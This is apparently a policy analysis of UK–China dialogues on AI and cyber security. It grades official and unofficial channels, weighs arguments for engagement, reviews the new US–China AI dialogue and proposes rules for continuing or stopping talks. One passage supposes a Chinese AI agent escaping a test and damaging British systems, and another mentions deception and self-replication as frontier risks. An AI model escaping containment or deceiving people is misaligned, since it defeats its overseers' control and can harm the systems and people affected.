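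RUSI and Peking University held their meetings on cyber security in March 2025 and on 12–13 January 2026. On 20 January Bloomberg reported that the two governments had set up an official Cyber Dialogue. Someone writing to a funder could put these events in one sentence and let the reader conclude that the meetings had led to the official dialogue.

The timing is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Two governments rarely agree on a new security channel within a week, so the January meeting was probably too late to affect the decision. That leaves the meeting in March 2025, which was about cybercrime, whereas the official channel is meant for threats to national security.

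Bloomberg also gave a different reason for the channel, which was that a series of hacking accusations had damaged relations. Officials dealing with those accusations would have seen the need to be able to reach their counterparts without a think tank's advice. Both events also came shortly before Keir Starmer's visit to Beijing, and a general improvement in relations could have made each of them easier to arrange. Officials who were already planning a channel could even have encouraged the experts to meet.

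Peking University's iGCU published its notice of the second meeting three weeks after Bloomberg's report. The notice describes closer ties between the two countries' think tanks but doesn't mention the official channel. The hosts may have had no connection with that channel, or they may have thought it unwise to claim one. heise online's *IT Security*, a German report, points out that neither government had officially mentioned the Cyber Dialogue, so discreet hosts would have kept quiet about it too.

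A British government paper could settle the question if it predated the agreement, recommended the channel and cited a proposal from the March 2025 meeting. An earlier draft without the recommendation would strengthen the evidence by showing what officials had intended before they heard the proposal. An email from RUSI to the Foreign Office would prove only that RUSI had sent the proposal.

A freedom of information request might turn up such a paper, but the government can withhold it on grounds of national security or international relations. An interview with an official who worked on the channel is a more realistic option. The interviewer should ask where the idea came from before mentioning RUSI, since people readily agree with an explanation someone else suggests.

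Hosts can make it much easier to judge whether a dialogue has changed anything by keeping a dated list of their proposals, the officials who received each one, and any replies. Before each meeting, they can also write down what they expect the two governments to do on the subject over the following year. If a government later adopts one of the dialogue's proposals when the hosts had predicted it would do nothing, that is better evidence of influence than the fact that the proposal came first.

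### How much matching wording should change an assessor's mind

The following calculation is illustrative, and its numbers don't come from any real dialogue. Suppose an assessor starts with a 30% probability that a dialogue shaped a policy, then finds wording from the dialogue's statement in the policy. Suppose also that such a match is twice as likely if the dialogue did shape the policy as if it didn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives:

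(0.30 × 2) ÷ (0.30 × 2 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.60 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 46%

In 100 such cases, the dialogue would have shaped the policy in 30. Matching wording would appear in 24 of those 30 (80%) and in 28 of the other 70 (40%). The dialogue would therefore have shaped the policy in 24 of the 52 cases with matching wording, or about 46%. Finding a match raises the probability of influence from 30% to about 46%, so it is still slightly more likely that the dialogue didn't shape the policy.

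The result depends heavily on how likely the match would be without the dialogue. If the same experts wrote both texts, or the phrase was already common, a match might be only 1.2 times as likely if the dialogue had shaped the policy as if it hadn't, and the probability would rise from 30% to 34%. The CnAISDA document is probably closer to this case. A drafting record that was ten times as likely if the dialogue had shaped the policy as if it hadn't would raise the probability from 30% to 81%.

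The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. An assessor who began with a 10% probability that the dialogue had influenced a document would reach only 18% after finding matching wording that was twice as likely with that influence as without it. It is also a mistake to count the same evidence twice. A second Chinese document that copied the phrase from the first adds almost nothing.

### The UK–China channels graded

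In the table below, "no public evidence" means that nobody has published evidence of a result at that level, though one may have occurred. The entries for the AI Dialogue and the Strategic Dialogue rely mainly on readouts from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A possible second round of the AI Dialogue counts as unconfirmed because the evidence for it rests on a doubtful date at MLex. The last three rows cover wider international work in which both countries take part. The China–Europe talks run by Tsinghua University's CISS are left out because nobody has confirmed that British experts attended.

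| Channel | Meeting held | Output published | Understanding changed | Policy changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–China AI Dialogue | Yes, 20 May 2025; second round unconfirmed | Chinese readout with four agreed points; no joint or British text | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Strategic Dialogue, on AI | Yes, February 2025 and June 2026 | AI named as a field for cooperation; no AI project | No public evidence | No public evidence; the AI Dialogue followed the 2025 meeting, but no document links them |
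| Cyber Dialogue | Reported by unnamed sources; no confirmed meeting | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Joint Commission on science | Yes, 11 November 2025 | Joint statement; AI not among its four research fields | No public evidence | No public evidence on AI |
| RUSI–Peking University, on cyber security | Yes, March 2025 and January 2026 | Two short notices without recommendations | No public evidence | No public evidence |
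| UK–China track 1.5 talks on AI | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Bletchley and Seoul summits | Yes, 2023 and 2024 | Bletchley Declaration; Seoul company commitments | No public evidence | Very probable influence on the wording of Chinese company commitments; no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments in 2025 |
| IDAIS | Yes, five meetings from 2023 to 2026 | Five joint statements | No public evidence | No public evidence; some shared people and ideas with CnAISDA |
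| International AI Safety Report | Joint written work | Two editions and an interim update | A Chinese foreign policy think tank has cited it; no evidence that it changed anyone's view | No public evidence |

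## Whether the talks are worth holding for Britain

Nobody has shown that the UK–China AI Dialogue changed a policy, so the case for holding it depends on its possible benefits and drawbacks. Both have changed since May 2025, mainly because the US and China now discuss AI directly with each other.

### The case for engagement

Singer wrote his essay in October 2024, as David Lammy was leaving for Beijing. He thought rivalry made most cooperation with China politically difficult and often technically unwise, and he didn't expect a rethink of British policy to extend to human rights or Chinese influence operations. He saw AI safety as one of the few exceptions, because terrorist misuse and loss of control would threaten both countries.

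Singer's best evidence that Beijing shared the concern came from documents the Communist Party wrote for its own officials. The decision of its 2024 Third Plenum, which set long-term economic and social policy, linked AI safety to public and national security. A study guide edited by Xi Jinping and three advisers repeated the link. These texts are more informative than remarks to foreign visitors, but because *anquan* can mean either safety or security, they don't prove that the party was thinking of the same dangers as Singer.

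Singer also thought Britain could be a bridge between Washington and Beijing, because it had founded the first AI safety institute and hosted the first summit, where both powers signed the same declaration. He wanted Britain and China to take up the three main proposals from the IDAIS meeting in Venice, which he thought were unlikely to strengthen China's offensive capabilities or reveal what Western systems could do. Singer runs unofficial US–China talks himself, so he is hardly a neutral judge of dialogue, and his evidence that Britain could play this role is a single summit whose declaration has no legal force.

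After the May 2025 meeting, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, suggested that since US–China talks "may have stalled", the British channel "may prove an important window" between China and the major Western countries.

### Objections and replies

Liz Truss objected in 2023 on grounds of values, urging Rishi Sunak to work with allies rather than with "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy", as Chatham House reported. But Britain can do both. It has agreements on AI with the United States and Canada, and its meeting with Chinese officials replaced neither. Truss's objection is stronger on subjects where political values decide the answer, such as what a chatbot may say about the government. Singer also wanted to keep those subjects off the agenda.

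The security objection has more evidence behind it. By 2023 Britain had barred Huawei from its 5G network and, with its allies, blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system. The heads of the British and American security services had jointly warned about China's growing technical capabilities. Britain's sanctions on two Chinese companies in late 2025 show the problem has continued. A government that tolerates or directs such attacks might also use talks on AI to find out what British testers know.

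That danger depends on what the two sides discuss. Officials reveal very little by comparing published regulations, but a joint test or a laboratory visit could reveal a lot. Singer wanted Britain to check every technical exchange for the risk that it would improve Chinese AI, and thought the government already had the expertise to do so. The security objection is therefore a good reason to restrict the agenda but a weaker reason to refuse to meet. Supporters of the talks sometimes reply that hostile activity makes contact more necessary. That may be true during a crisis, but there is no evidence that talking about AI has reduced Chinese hacking.

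Critics also fear that talks give Beijing standing. The May 2025 meeting partly supports this concern, because the only official account is Chinese and most of the agreed points match China's existing programme at the United Nations. But Britain also gained standing when a Chinese delegation came to Bletchley, and Beijing needs British recognition less now that Xi has discussed AI with Donald Trump at three summits in 2026. Britain could address much of the remaining concern by publishing its own account of the talks.

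A related fear is that China can use talks to gain time, discussing frontier risks abroad while doing little about them at home. In April 2025, less than a month before the dialogue, China finalised its first national standards on generative AI security. An early preparatory document had mentioned deception, self-replication and help with malware or biological and chemical weapons, but AI Safety in China reported that the drafters removed this reference and did not restore it in the final version. The main standard lists 31 risks for companies to test for, in five categories, one of which is violation of "core socialist values". TC260's framework of September 2026 covers frontier risks, but only as guidance.

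The best reply to the critics is that talks gain time only if Britain postpones something because of them. Britain isn't known to have done so, and it imposed the sanctions on the two companies about seven months after the AI Dialogue. The United States likewise tightened its chip restrictions days before Trump met Xi in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A minister can check by asking officials which decisions they have delayed because of the talks, and if there are any, the critics have a point.

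Friction with Washington was a more serious risk in 2023 than it is now. Chatham House described an underlying expectation that Britain would move closer to the American approach to China. An American administration with its own AI dialogue can't easily object to Britain having one, though it could object to what Britain shares. AISI's testing depends on the consent of developers, many of them American. If a developer suspected that test results for its models had reached a Chinese laboratory, it could withdraw access, and Britain would probably lose more than it could gain from the dialogue. British officials should tell Washington the agenda in advance and keep unpublished test results out of the talks.

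### The Chinese complaint

Beijing also objects to how Britain handles the relationship. Ambassador Zheng complained that some in Britain overstretch national security. *Envoy calls for deepening Sino-UK sci-tech exchanges* (Xing, 2025) reports that he opposed "exclusive blocs or arrangements, bilateral or multilateral" in the same speech. Taken literally, that could include Britain's AI agreements with its allies.

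Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, made the complaint more precisely a year later, about talks with the United States. She warned against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange and the movement of skilled people. Her essay, as summarised by AI Safety in China, also supported cooperation on cyberattacks, loss of control and early warning. She objected to vague restrictions, and Britain has been vague at times. The UK–China Joint Commission on science left AI out of its priorities for joint research without explaining why, so a university can't tell which projects the government would accept.

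But China also defines national security broadly. Two days before Zheng's speech, it published a white paper that placed AI within a national security framework of more than 20 domains, though the paper also opposed overstretching national security. Beijing has since proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that are trained with sensitive data and capable of hacking, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. British officials can fairly point out that both governments restrict AI for security reasons, and propose that each explain where it draws the line. They could start by publishing a short list of what Britain will not share, which would be at least as useful to British universities as to Beijing.

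### The US–China dialogue

The US and China had held no formal talks on AI risks for two years when Trump visited China on 13–15 May 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry then announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said its aim would be to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

The US and Chinese governments have given different accounts of what happened next. China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

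Xi's state visit to Washington ended the next day. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to establish an AI dialogue, with the "next round" in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, which relies on the American account, describes the November talks as the first. The November session was therefore the second round by China's count, although it was the first under the new name.

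Bessent set out his aims for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, and to be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel for these alerts or what would happen after one.

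*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave the date of the session as the 27th and said officials were preparing it within the trade mechanism. As of early December, no public report confirms that the session took place or says that either side cancelled it, so it is too early to cite it as a success or a failure.

The clearest claim of a result comes from the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both Bessent's claim and Xinhua's version, in which Xi said that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains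 under human control". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account is similarly general and does not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

Britain's limited results with China look less unusual next to those of the United States, which has far more influence in Beijing, yet whose main claimed result also rests on one side's account.

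### What remains of the British role

The new US–China dialogue weakens the argument that Britain can be a bridge between the two countries. Bessent has said the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, much the same dangers that Singer wanted Britain to raise. The US and China don't need Britain to carry messages on these subjects while they are meeting directly.

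Some influential Chinese experts also see little role for anyone other than China and the United States. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations argued that only these two countries had the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world to effective AI governance. Cai at least partly disagreed, arguing that governance could not become a closed club of a few technological powers, but the countries she wanted to include were those of the Global South.

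The Chinese government's position leaves some room for Britain. When a journalist asked whether the US–China dialogue would be enough for global AI governance, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it an important pathway but said that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Beijing has said the same for years, so his answer doesn't show special interest in Britain, but it does mean that China has not committed to dealing with Washington alone.

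Britain also has competition from other European countries. The Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers met in Beijing on 25 November 2026 and issued a joint statement in which they recognised a need for international cooperation on AI and supported stronger multilateral governance of its military uses, according to the Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網 (*中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*). Relations between the two countries had been poor. American restrictions prevent the Dutch company ASML from selling its newest chip-making machines to China, and in 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. The statement contains no joint project, but the UK–China AI Dialogue has not produced any text endorsed by both governments.

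Britain still has three plausible uses for its own channel. One is as a reserve if the American talks stall again, which could easily happen. The US–China dialogue is part of a trade mechanism, and the two countries' trade truce needs renewing by 10 January 2027. In November China threatened countermeasures against the new American chip restrictions, and it was still attacking the restrictions in early December. The British and Chinese foreign ministries run the UK channel, so a quarrel over tariffs need not interrupt it. But a reserve channel is useful only if the officials know one another and meet regularly, and the UK–China AI Dialogue has had only one confirmed meeting.

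The UK–China channel could also handle incidents that affect Britain. Nothing published so far suggests that the US–China alert channel would include the British government if a Chinese AI agent escaped from a test and damaged British systems. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Britain could make that mistake as easily as the United States. A named contact on each side and an agreed definition of what to report would be a modest and useful result for a second round. The contacts would need a direct line to the security officials responsible for any Cyber Dialogue.

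The third use concerns nuclear weapons, where Britain's status doesn't depend on building leading AI models. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, has proposed extending the US–China consensus on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia. The AI Dialogue is the wrong place to negotiate this proposal, which involves five governments and their defence ministries, but British officials could use it to ask whether the Chinese government supports Sun's idea.

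### What Britain can share with allies and with China

Any British partnership with China on AI security would have to be much narrower than the one Britain renewed with Canada in October 2026. Britain and Canada have exchanged intelligence for decades as members of the Five Eyes alliance, so their officials already have rules for handling each other's secrets. In principle, Britain could tell Canada about a weakness in an unreleased model, if the developer agreed, and the two countries could test the model together.

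China can't have that kind of access. A Chinese partner has no comparable agreement with Britain on secrecy, and might have to pass on what it learned to the state. But several useful things don't depend on trust:

- published test methods, and public software such as Inspect;
- definitions, for example of an AI incident;
- explanations of each country's regulations and how officials apply them;
- a warning about an incident already under way, limited to what the other side needs in order to protect itself.

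The last item is the hardest to agree on. Britain could tell Canada how an attack worked and which model was involved, but a warning to China would have to leave out details that could help someone repeat the attack. British officials would need to decide in advance who could authorise such a warning. It might still be worth sending if it stopped Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack.

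Britain's partnership with Canada is therefore a poor standard for judging its talks with China. Those talks can be worthwhile without joint testing, as long as ministers don't imply that they amount to a similar partnership.

### The G20 presidency

Andy Burnham wants Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to produce AI standards, which both China and the United States will have to accept. The government has not published a plan for winning China's support or said whether the AI Dialogue is part of the preparations.

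Washington may be harder to persuade than Beijing. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of what he calls superintelligence, according to VOA. China supports global governance in general, but prefers to work through the UN and will want any text to include help for developing countries. The United States would probably reject a British draft that looked like regulation, and China would give little help to one that ignored development.

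Britain's best chance is to start with subjects the two powers have already discussed with each other, such as human control, sharing testing practices and reporting serious incidents. G20 members could agree to name a contact for AI incidents and use a common reporting form, which would commit them to much less than binding rules on models would.

If British officials want to use the AI Dialogue to hear Chinese objections before they circulate a draft, the G20 plan means they need another round in the first half of 2027. If the two sides can't arrange one by then, the channel will have been of little use to the presidency, and officials should consider what other purpose it serves.

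### When to continue, narrow or stop

On the evidence so far, one more round is worth holding. It would take a few officials some time and travel, and the agenda can exclude most of what makes the talks risky. The case for an open-ended series is much weaker. After each round, a British official could use the following conditions to decide whether to hold another.

| Decision | Conditions | What to do |
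|---|---|---|
| Continue | Both sides agree on a specific question and name someone to follow it up; Britain can publish its own account; the talks have delayed no British security decision | Set the next date before the delegations leave, and review the channel after two more rounds |
| Narrow | The Chinese side repeatedly asks for unpublished technical details; an ally or developer raises a justified concern about information; most of the time goes on chips or general principles | Restrict the talks to incident contacts and published policy, and leave technical subjects to unofficial meetings with their own clearance |
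| Stop | Officials find that someone used the dialogue for espionage; China makes it conditional on Britain dropping sanctions or export controls; two rounds in a row produce no answer to any British question | End the series, but keep one named contact for emergencies |

An emergency contact is no less useful after a hostile speech or new sanctions, and a friendly summit doesn't make it safe to share more, so none of these events should by itself decide whether the talks are worth holding. A major Chinese cyberattack on Britain is harder to judge, because ministers might reasonably suspend regular meetings in protest but would then have more need of someone in Beijing to call. They should therefore keep the emergency contact out of any suspension.

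The official should also ask each year whether another channel could do this work better. If the US–China dialogue begins to publish useful results and admits other countries, Britain may gain more by joining it than by running its own. If that dialogue collapses in a dispute over chips, the British channel will matter more, and its second round should take place soon, even with a very short agenda.
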